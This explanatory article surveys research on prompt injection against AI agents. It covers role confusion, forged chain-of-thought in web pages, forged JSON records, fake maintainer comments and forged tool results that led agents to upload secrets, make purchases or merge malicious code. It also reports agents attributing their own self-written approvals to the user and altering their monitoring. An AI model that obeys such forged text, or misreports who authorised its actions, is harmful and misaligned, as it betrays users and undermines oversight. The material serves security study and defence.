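# How crafted inputs distort an AI agent's picture of its situation

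## What an agent knows about its situation

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools (a search engine, a mailbox, a payment service) and act on the results. People use agents to write code, browse the web, sort email and buy things. The model can't directly see the world it acts on. Before each step it reads a limited amount of text, called its context window, which must contain everything it takes into account about the task, including who set it. Strangers write some of that text, and a stranger can word a passage so that it gives the agent a false picture of its situation and what people want from it. The agent may then do harm while doing what would have been its job if the picture were true.

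### The loop, step by step

An office manager at a small company might ask an AI email assistant to pay the latest invoice from a longtime supplier. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a context. The context begins with the system prompt, where the developer has described the assistant's job, listed its tools and set some rules, such as paying only suppliers in the company's address book and checking with the manager before paying more than a set amount. The manager's request comes after the system prompt.

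The model reads both and produces more text, in this case a tool call, which is a short structured request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness checks the call against whatever permissions it enforces, runs the search and adds the result, a few messages with their senders, dates and opening lines, to the end of the context. Then it runs the model again on the whole text. This time the model produces a call to open the newest message, and the harness adds the body of the email and the text of the attached invoice. The next call might look up past payments. The one after that makes the payment, with an amount and an account number that the model has copied from the invoice. The harness adds the bank's reply to the context as well, and the model produces a message telling the manager that the money has gone out.

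*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, divides the same cycle into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves background documents if it has a store of them, reasons about a plan if its developer has set it up to, and generates a tool call. The environment then executes the call, the result returns to the context, and the cycle starts over. Web agents follow a similar cycle. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), the agent receives an observation of a page and returns a browser action, which changes the page and produces the next observation.

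The text an agent's model reads can get long. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. It says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn of conversation. When the user sends a follow-up, the next prompt also includes every earlier turn and its tool outputs. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the user's own message is only the bottom layer of a much larger prompt. For the email assistant, the manager's one sentence may be a tiny fraction of what the model reads, and other people's mail may be most of it. Once the history outgrows the window, the harness has to shorten it, often by compaction, which replaces it with a summary. Some agents also load notes from earlier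 sessions, called persistent memory.

### One sequence of tokens

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence. For every possible next token the model computes a probability, given all the tokens so far:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the reply or tool call is complete. The harness puts role labels between stretches of text to mark each as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. These labels are also tokens, included among the x's with everything else.

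Ordinary programs take different kinds of input through separate interfaces. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent keeps every input in one context memory, divided only by separators, and that the model processes the whole as "a unified semantic sequence". In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". That is right about the mechanism, but the labels that mark where text comes from still have some effect, because developers train models to give the system and the user more weight than a web page. This learned tendency competes with other cues, including how a passage sounds. Researchers call it role confusion when a model judges the speaker by the sound of the text instead of the label.

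The formula also implies that if two different states of the world produce the same tokens, the model assigns the same probabilities in both. Suppose a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sends a routine-looking invoice with a new account number. The context may then be identical, character for character, to the one that an honest supplier would produce after changing banks. However carefully the model reads that context, it needs more evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, to tell the two cases apart. By contrast, when the body of an email contains a forged order from the manager, the search result still begins with the tool label, and a model that gave the label enough weight would not fall for the forgery. So an agent can go wrong because it misuses information in its context or because its context never held the information it needed, and training the model helps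 mainly with misuse.

### Four things to get right

Before the assistant pays, its context has to be right about four things.

- Who is asking. The order to pay should come from the manager. A passage in an email that reads like a note from the manager is still a passage in an email.
- What the facts are. The assistant needs the right supplier, the newest invoice, the correct amount and the correct account. It gets these from tool results, and outsiders fill in many of the fields.
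- What has already happened. Perhaps the company paid this invoice last week. Perhaps the manager approved a new account number, or perhaps some text merely describes such an approval. For steps earlier in the task, the model has only the record in its context to go by.
- What is permitted. The spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and the duty to check with the manager all reach the model as text, even where the harness also enforces them in code.

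An attacker needs to falsify only one part of an agent's picture of its situation. An assistant that correctly understands its user and its rules will still send money to a thief if it has the wrong account number. One error can also cause another. A false record of a manager's approval makes the agent wrong about what has happened, and therefore about what it is permitted to do.

### Trusted and untrusted content

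Whether content deserves trust depends on who could have written it. Wang and colleagues classify the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment that returns them. They classify retrieved documents and training data as partially trusted because most researchers assume these are clean, while some study attackers who tamper with them.

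An untrusted observation is any content the agent reads that an outsider could have written, even if it doesn't look like a message. *It's a TRAP!* illustrates its method with an attack in the location field of a calendar event, which the agent reads when the user asks for the event's details. The benchmark focuses on text in fields that any user can edit, because those are typically all an attacker controls on a real platform. Text can also carry a label that doesn't match its origin. If the manager copies a paragraph from a web page into the request, the agent receives a stranger's words labeled as the user's.

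"Trust" here can mean authority (whose orders the agent should follow) or credibility (whose statements it should believe). The supplier has no authority over the assistant, but the assistant cannot pay the bill unless it believes the supplier about the amount due. Wang and colleagues call jobs like this context-dependent tasks, in which the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds. They found that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks the prompt fully specifies, and that many defences look effective on those benchmarks because they suppress what the agent reads from its surroundings. Such a defence might keep an email assistant safe but also prevent it from paying an invoice.

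Prompt injection attacks put text into a model's input to take control of what the model does. The attacker can type the text to the model, which is direct prompt injection, or place it in content that an agent will read while working for someone else, which is indirect prompt injection. Indirect injection matters most for agents, and it takes two forms. Instruction injection succeeds when the agent obeys outside text as a command. Agent data injection succeeds when the agent mistakes outside text for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a tool's result, and then reasons correctly from a false premise.

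Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites the WASP benchmark, in which simple injections written by people partly hijacked web agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but far fewer attacks reached their final goal. A success rate also means little without the agent's utility, the share of ordinary tasks it still completes, because email attacks on an assistant that never opens its mail have a success rate of zero.

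### Where the terms come from

In September 2022 the engineer Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with having used the name in May 2022. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, and Willison compared this to SQL injection, a database attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison wanted the same separation for language models.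 One GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but injections in the input still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison thought the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve on the architectures of the time.

In those early cases the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by third parties and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". An attacker could leave text on a public page for a search tool to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built around GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. They argued that processing retrieved text had become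 comparable to running arbitrary code. Research has since shifted toward indirect injection, which is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025. The other 17 concern direct injection.

### Two ways of classifying the attacks

*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has included an entry for "AI Agent Context Poisoning" since September 2025. MITRE defines this as manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions, which lets an adversary "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". According to the entry, an adversary can plant instructions or preferences in the agent's memory, where they carry over into later sessions, or in a conversation thread, where they last as long as the thread does. In a shared Slack channel, for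 example, one participant's message can change how the agent treats everyone else. Larger context windows make the problem worse because planted text stays in the context longer.

The definition is narrower than the name suggests, because it requires a persistent change in the agent's behaviour. A false account number that misleads the email assistant once poisons its context in the ordinary sense, but does not meet the definition. MITRE covers such cases under other headings. "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" covers both false information and malicious instructions in sources that an agent consults through its tools. Another entry covers malicious prompts that enter through public-facing applications, for example in emails or images of invoices.

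In their DeepMind paper, Franklin and colleagues use the term "AI Agent Traps" for content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that comes across it. They sort these traps into six classes by the part of the agent each class targets.

| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in a page's code that people do not see on screen |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording that tilts the agent's conclusions |
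| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Fabricated statements in a document store that the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | A command that makes the agent send private data to an attacker |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A signal that sends many similar agents after one scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Output that exploits the overseer's cognitive biases |

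Perception traps work because an agent parses layers of a page that a browser never displays. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment on 280 web pages in which adversarial instructions in these layers changed 15 to 29% of summaries, depending on the model. Reasoning traps work without instructions. For example, models judge the same text differently when only the author's name changes, which matters for an assistant that sees a sender's name above every email. Memory traps can persist after a session ends, and a poisoned document store can mislead many users.

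It is less clear how well the evidence supports all six classes. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a post on X in which Franklin says every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as a more theoretical threat. Later work has also adopted only part of the scheme. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) turns four of the classes into new test categories, but its semantic manipulation category covers only false stories about a model's own identity, not slanted wording.

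Classifying attacks by component also separates attacks that rely on the same mistake. Franklin and colleagues file fake phone notifications under action, because the agent ends up doing what the attacker wants, with success rates of up to 93% in one test environment. But the agent's mistake is about who is speaking, since it takes an outsider's text for a message from the operating system. The invoice with the thief's account number is hard to place because it contains nothing hidden, no instruction beyond the ordinary request for payment, and only neutral wording. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests AI security agents on tasks seeded with traps, also sorts its traps by the part of the loop they target, but it separates those that try to make the agent follow an instruction from those that fabricate evidence. In one of its traps, the agent accepts a false confirmation and submits a wrong result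 without being told to.

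## Text that passes for the user or for the model's own reasoning

A forged order from the manager can fool an email assistant even though the harness has labeled it as tool output. Models that reason before they act produce working notes, which researchers call a chain of thought. These notes have their own label in the context, and the model relies on them to choose its next step. An attacker can also exploit that reliance by writing text in the style of the notes.

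Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace both failures to role confusion. They argue that cues anyone can forge, such as writing style, usually outweigh the role label. They tested this by measuring which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text before it replies.

### How a role probe works

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a token from its hidden state. Ye and colleagues used probes to predict the role label around the text.

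Real conversations make poor training data for such a probe because their labels and styles are correlated. Text under the user label usually looks like a question or a request, and text under the reasoning label looks like analysis. A probe could score well by recognizing questions without learning anything about labels.

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary text, none from a conversation, and made five identical copies of each, one for each label (system, user, reasoning, assistant for the model's reply, and tool). They ran the labeled copies through a model, discarded the hidden states of the labels themselves and trained the probe on the rest, about 1.28 million tokens per model. They also added filler so that the probe could not infer the label from a token's position. The probe could therefore learn only how a label changes the model's processing of the words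 inside it.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token with hidden state h, it gives each role r a probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where the sum runs over all the roles and training sets the weights w and b. "CoTness" is the probability of the reasoning role (CoT stands for chain of thought), "Userness" is the probability of the user role, and "Toolness" and "Systemness" follow the same pattern. A score for a passage is the average over its tokens. High CoTness means that the model's internal state resembles the state a real reasoning label produces, which is a different matter from whether a person would say the text sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, a kind of text it had never met in training.

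### Style against label

The first demonstration used one short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. Ye and colleagues then removed every label, and the same reasoning still averaged 83%, even though the probe had learned only how labels affect hidden states. When they wrapped the whole conversation in the user label, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

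So text that sounds like the model's reasoning produces much the same hidden state as a reasoning label would. In this conversation, a label that contradicted the style did not undo the effect.

One conversation on one model is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues also tested 200 conversations on four open-weight models. They put messages written by real users under the tool label, the label a forged command carries when it reaches an agent. If the label determined how the models interpreted the text, Userness would fall to around zero.

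| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style clearly outweighed the label, but switching to the label still raised Toolness by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The boundary between roles is therefore weak enough for ordinary prose to override, though the paper's claim that it "does not exist in latent space" (among the hidden states) is too strong.

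Position was the dominant cue for system prompts. When Ye and colleagues placed gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly labeled, 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation, it scored about 5% Systemness, while unlabeled text at the very start scored close to 100%. This fits an earlier result in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Models fine-tuned to tell system text from user text often learned shortcuts instead, judging by the type of task or by how near the text was to the beginning.

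Other researchers have looked only at behavior, which lets them test more models. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), a user pastes in a text to edit and types a comment after it. Without a marked boundary, all 20 models sometimes worked the comment into the edited text, and 17 did so more often when the comment matched the pasted text in style. Matching the style also changed the comment's meaning, so style may not be the whole cause. Explicit boundary markers significantly reduced the mistake in 19 of the 20 models, while a blank line made no significant difference.

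Plain words can also work like labels, and anyone who can write on a web page can use them. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 adopted the content of a passage 95.6% of the time when the word "Instruction" introduced it, 72.4% with no introduction, and 11.4% when the word "Example" introduced it.

### Forged reasoning in a web page

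Ye and colleagues next tested whether an attacker could use this against an agent. The agent could run commands on a computer that held a file of secrets, and its task was to summarize a web page. The researchers made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. Both versions hid a command, written as if by the user, to send the secrets to an outside server. One also hid a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. The attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send the file.

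The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on most of the OpenAI models tested, but 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. In one recorded run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent began by noting that it must not upload secrets, then followed the forged conclusion and uploaded them. Probes on gpt-oss-20b scored the forged reasoning at an average of 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness, although all of it had arrived in a tool result.

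The second version of the page differed from the first in style but also contained an argument, which may have persuaded the models. Ye and colleagues tested this with two controls, using improper requests typed into a chat rather than the agent task. In one, they replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the color of the user's shirt. The attacks succeeded about as often (60%, against 63% with plausible reasons), so the quality of the argument can't have mattered much. In the other, a second model reworded each forgery to keep its argument but remove the style of the target's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness on gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 29%.

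A model might still catch a forgery if it could recognize which thoughts it had produced. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this on four open-weight models from different developers. They altered the reasoning in half the cases, warned the model that someone might have tampered with it, and asked whether anyone had. Accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when they had deleted the second half of the reasoning or swapped in another model's. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

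The models also spotted changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. They did best at locating an irrelevant step the researchers had inserted, which suggests that they notice oddities in a text and have no special knowledge of having written it. Closed models may do better, but Napa and colleagues could not test them because their providers do not let outsiders supply the start of a model's reasoning.

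### One command, a thousand attempts

Most injections imitate a user, and users have no uniform style that a researcher could add or strip away. Ye and colleagues instead varied Userness by keeping the exact wording of one malicious command and writing 212 frames to surround it. Some frames included a plain-language claim about who wrote the command, some imitated the labels of other companies' models, and some gave no hint of a speaker. They then ran 1,000 attempts against a gpt-oss-20b agent, each with a randomly chosen frame and one of ten web pages, and measured Userness only on the words of the command.

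The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group of attempts to 70% in the highest. Frames that named the user as the speaker made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A false statement in ordinary text about who was speaking changed how the model represented an identical command.

Userness adds to what a frame's declared role predicts about an attack's success. Frames that name the user might make better attacks for some unrelated reason and raise Userness as a side effect, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from Userness while controlling for the role each frame declared. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. On that estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e to the power 0.601) among frames that declare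 the same role.

### Whether the confusion causes the failure

In all these experiments the researchers changed the text, and both the probe's score and the model's behavior changed with it. This is good evidence that forgeable wording affects both, but it doesn't show that the wording affects behavior by changing the role the model assigns to the text. Style could shift the score and the behavior separately. A direct test would change the model's internal representation of the role while keeping the text the same.

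Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), tried this for forged reasoning in chat requests, after reproducing the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b. Mogford first used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering changed CoTness a great deal but barely changed how often the attacks succeeded. Steering along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones also had little effect on their success, so the tool was too weak for the first result to count as evidence against role confusion.

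Patching, which replaces hidden states with those from another run, was strong enough to affect the success rate. Putting the states from a reworded, unsuccessful forgery into a successful one cut the rate from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the role. Two other observations made Mogford lean toward doubt. About 95% of the internal difference between original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and CoTness stopped predicting success among forgeries written in the same style. Having tested 16 requests on one model, Mogford left the question open.

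Replying on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, Ye agreed that the probe's directions are measurements, not the internal cause, and added that the team's early steering results were not robust. Ye instead based the causal claim on the fixed-command experiment, using an argument from economics. Researchers who cannot directly control a suspected cause can sometimes randomize something that influences it, called an instrument, and see whether the outcome changes too. Here the frame is the instrument and perceived role is the suspected cause. The inference works only if frames affect compliance solely through perceived role. Ye argued that any other cause would have to vary with the true labels, respond to false declarations and act before the model complies, and that anything meeting those conditions would be role identity or part of it. Ye accepted that the rewording experiment is weaker because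 rewording changes many things at once.

That argument is reasonable, but "role identity" may cover more than one thing. An internal signal meaning "this is an order to carry out" would meet all three conditions without representing anyone as the speaker. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied roughly this kind of signal in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave models the same command either to execute or as part of a note to summarize, with and without quotation marks. Probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could tell the two uses apart even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role from training to test. The probes scored about 0.92 AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), while a classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. So these models use more than formatting to distinguish orders from material to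 work on.

It is less clear whether models use the distinction between roles. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen a simple choice between two tools, using paired prompts that differed in the tool requested but not in role. They then swapped only the part of the hidden state that lay along the role direction. The swap reversed 82–98% of choices in later layers and none in earlier layers. This shows that the choice is sensitive to that direction, but not that role normally decides it.

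The same kind of edit then failed on realistic attacks. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected commands, editing Qwen along the role direction left the attack success rate near its initial 34.6%. Editing along a different direction, which the researchers computed by comparing runs in which the model was hijacked with runs in which it resisted, lowered the rate to 21.2%. Evidently, a role signal that a probe can read does not always control what an agent does. These are small, older models, and the signal differs from the one Ye and colleagues measured, so the result limits the scope of their account without refuting it.

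Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found partial support for role confusion in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They adapted the role probes to measure how far injected text registered as system text, and compared attacks with harmless inputs. The score distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs (AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma) better than it distinguished failed attacks from them (0.63 and 0.76), as expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. But a measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's instruction distinguished successful attacks better still (0.95 and 0.89). Role confusion may be part of what happens when an injection works, or another symptom of it.

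All of the internal evidence comes from models whose weights are public, because a probe needs access to hidden states. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but used only gpt-oss-20b for the 1,000 attempts. They report in their online write-up that this model separates all the roles unusually well, and that a linear probe can pick out the reasoning role less often in other models. They showed that forged reasoning worked on OpenAI's closed models, but could only infer role confusion there from the models' behavior.

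### Agents that mistake their own words for the user's

Similar mistakes occur with no attacker present. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos, wrote itself a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish, and then published the article. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that he had written the message. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this fault is distinct from ordinary hallucination and from a lack of permission controls. Edward James Young reports that Claude Code, left to monitor other models' training in a loop, sometimes wrote messages as if from a human and then changed its monitoring to follow them.

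Ye and colleagues classify such cases as role confusion and warn that it is particularly dangerous in agents, because users grant permission through their messages. An agent that mistakes its own text for the user's can approve its own actions. These are individual reports about a closed model whose internal states were not measured, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often or by what mechanism. They suggest that an attacker's skill at imitation is only part of the problem.

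### Recognizing a source and recognizing an attack

Suppose the email assistant reads a forged order from the manager in the body of a message and ignores it. It may have recognized that the order came from an email, which has no authority to give orders, or it may have recognized the wording from examples of attacks in its training. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorization, a distinction they take from Wang, Jiang and colleagues. Role perception would protect the assistant however an attack was phrased, but memorization protects it only against attacks that resemble ones it has seen.

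A test made up of familiar attacks can't distinguish a model that has memorized those attacks from one that relies on the tool label, but a new attack can. In the web-page experiment, most of the models ignored a hidden command almost every time, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that they relied on the tool label. But when the researchers added forged reasoning and left the label unchanged, most attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues conclude that the earlier resistance came from memorization. Attackers who adapt to a model's defenses exploit the same weakness.

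This pair leaves out a third possibility, that a model identifies an injection and follows it anyway. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes to detect whether an agent has just read an injection, regardless of what it does next. Gupta and Tembey summarize the results for Qwen3-8B, where the probe correctly flagged 634 injected turns. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. In another 31%, it never discussed the risk. Better perception would not be enough for a model like this, because it would also have to act on what it recognized.

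Ye and colleagues report that newer closed models mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would still be a judgment of style. Their evidence is anecdotal, and outsiders can't probe the models to check. If they are right, these models must sometimes discount their real reasoning too, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable guide to what they will do. Memorization causes a similar problem with ordinary commands, because an agent that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also resist when its user really wants a file uploaded.

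## Outside text that passes for trusted data

An email assistant that refuses every order in its mail could still pay a thief, because it has to take some facts from the mail to pay anyone. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on those facts. In an agent data injection, the agent keeps working on the user's task but acts on a fact the attacker forged. In one of the paper's tests, an agent that obeyed 0.2% of injected commands accepted forged data 49.1% of the time.

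### The two equations

Choi and colleagues split an agent's context into an instruction, I, and agent data, D. The instruction is the system prompt and the user's request. The data is everything the agent gathers as it works, including the record of its own tool calls, and is divided into trusted data, D_T, and untrusted data, D_U. The tools or the agent itself generate the trusted data, such as an email's sender field or the name of the tool that fetched it. Outsiders can write the untrusted data, such as the email's subject line and body.

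An attacker who can write an email or a comment can add some text, D_A, to the untrusted part, which then becomes D_U ‖ D_A. An instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The left side is the model's output for the context it really received. The right side is its output for an imaginary context in which the attacker's text belonged to the instruction, and the ≈ sign means that the two outputs are almost the same. For agent data injection the left side stays as it was and the right side changes:

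LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The model responds as if a tool had produced the attacker's text. The instruction doesn't change, so the model still has the right task.

In the invoice example, a thief emails the company from an ordinary account. The mail server correctly records the thief's address as the sender, and that record is part of D_T. In the body, which is part of D_U, the thief includes text formatted like the record of a second email, with the supplier's address as its sender and a new account number. The mailbox search returns one message, but the model reads it as two. The manager asked the model to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the supplier is in the address book, and the forged message looks like the latest invoice. The forged record contains no order. If the thief had instead forged an order from the manager, the first equation would apply, and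 a model trained to ignore orders in tool results might have stopped the payment.

Role labels can't help much here, even if a model follows them perfectly, because the true sender, the forged sender and the body of the email all arrive in the same tool result, under the same label. Training a model to separate instructions from data doesn't teach it which parts of the data an outsider could have written.

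Choi and colleagues confirmed the misattribution on ChatGPT and Claude with email tools connected, but they did not confirm a payment. When the user asked who had sent a message, both assistants named the person in the forged record. In a similar test on Slack, an ordinary workspace member posted a message that led Claude Code to attribute sensitive statements to the channel's administrator. Such false attributions can do damage even if the agent takes no harmful action.

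"Trusted" refers to who produced a piece of data and does not guarantee that the data is true or complete. In the hacked mailbox case, the sender field is accurate and the lie is in the body, where anyone could put one. This attack is not agent data injection as Choi and colleagues define it, and a defense that only stopped models from misreading records would let the invoice through.

### Why a parser reads the record correctly

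Tools usually return their results in a structured format, most often JSON, which consists of named fields with values. Characters called delimiters show where one field or record ends and the next begins. An ordinary program reads JSON with a parser, which applies fixed rules. If the body of an email contains a delimiter, the mail tool escapes it by adding a mark so that the parser treats the character as ordinary text. A parser would always read the thief's email as one message with one sender and a strange-looking body.

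A language model learns from its training data what the boundary between two records tends to look like, instead of applying fixed rules, so text that looks enough like a boundary can have the effect of one. Choi and colleagues call this probabilistic delimiter injection, because a model interprets data probabilistically and a forged delimiter doesn't have to match the real one exactly.

SQL injection also relies on delimiters, but the attacker must use the exact characters that the database's grammar recognizes, because the parser ignores anything else. Programmers can therefore list and escape those characters. Escaping does little to protect a model, because an escaped delimiter can still work as a delimiter. Choi and colleagues found that forged JSON records with escaped delimiters succeeded 41.8% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Variants with substitute characters that a JSON parser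 would reject succeeded 35.8 to 43.3% of the time.

Across six models, forgeries that formed a complete record succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time, while loose fields that formed no valid structure succeeded 11.8 to 20.0% of the time. The models seem to respond to the overall pattern of a record more than to any single mark in it, much as they respond to the style of a passage when they confuse roles.

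In the email example, the tool gives the model a correct structure, which any parser could recover, and the model misreads it. *Agent Data Injection*, a blog post by the security company FPT IS about the research, wrongly places the flaw outside the model, which it describes as reading "exactly the structure it was handed".

### A button, an author and a check that never happened

The main demonstrations used commercial and open-source agents. The attacker in each could post content online from an ordinary account, but could not tamper with the agent, its tools or the user's request. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew how the agent laid out its data, and they found this out for every product they attacked.

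In the first demonstration, a shopper asked a web agent to summarize a product's reviews. Web agents usually give their model a condensed version of a page instead of its raw code. A tool reduces the page to a list of buttons, links and passages of text, each with a short identifier. To click something, the model outputs an identifier, and the agent looks it up in a table that isn't included in the model's input.

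One of the reviews contained text that looked like a list entry for a button that would reveal more of the review. The entry carried the identifier of the real purchase button. To get the rest of the review for its summary, the model issued a command to click the fake button. The model had misinterpreted the identifier, but the table correctly matched it to the purchase button, so the agent clicked that button and bought the product. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.

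The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The other three agents numbered the elements of a page in order, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's number. Atlas gave each element a random identifier at runtime, after the attacker had written the review. Even if the model treated the fake button as real, the attacker could not connect it to the real purchase button.

In the second demonstration, coding agents were misled about who had written a comment. Software projects often discuss bugs in public threads where anyone can reply. A developer who had run into a known error asked an agent to apply the fix recommended by the project's maintainer, a sensible precaution in a public thread. The agents generally refused to run a command suggested by an unknown user. But when a stranger posted a comment containing text that looked like a separate comment from a maintainer,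 Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the forged author and ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. The precaution gave the attacker a reason to forge the maintainer's name, because the agents relied on that name when deciding whether to run a command.

The last main attack made the agent believe it had already done something it hadn't. The developer asked it to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and to merge the change if it looked good. Normally the agent reads the description of the change and then calls a tool to fetch the code. The attacker's description contained a forged record of that tool call, with a request for the code and a result showing a harmless edit. The same three coding agents assumed they had already checked the code, never fetched the real version and merged a malicious change.

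Choi and colleagues regard forging a tool's result as the most flexible of the attacks, because it lets an attacker fake any trusted data that tools return. If the result is a convincing record of a check, the model has no reason to repeat the check. A shopping agent, for instance, might rely on a price comparison that never took place.

### What the user was asked to approve

By default, the coding agents ask their users before running a command. This did not stop the attacks, because the users got their account of the situation from the deceived agent. In Choi and colleagues' Claude Code example, the confirmation box described the malicious package as the maintainer's suggestion. The box for the merge showed the command and the pull request number, but nothing about what the code contained. A developer could have caught the forgery by opening the pull request and reading the code, but they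 had given that work to the agent.

Accounts of how Claude in Chrome asks for approval differ. Choi and colleagues describe a box that asked permission to click on the website but did not identify the button. FPT IS describes a plan that the user approves before the agent has read the page, so the plan can list only harmless steps. The two sources may have seen different versions or settings. Neither the box nor the plan warned the user that a purchase was coming.

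FPT IS also describes a run in which the agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, identified the planted review as an injection just after placing the order. It then refused to click "OK" in the box that followed, although that button only dismissed the receipt.

Choi and colleagues informed all the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied. FPT IS dates the reports to January 2026 and says Choi later told a news site that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's site, Choi reports that the attack on Claude in Chrome still worked with Opus 4.8, then among the newest models. FPT IS reports that it also worked with Claude Sonnet 5, but knows of no case in which criminals have used the method.

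### How often models misread their data

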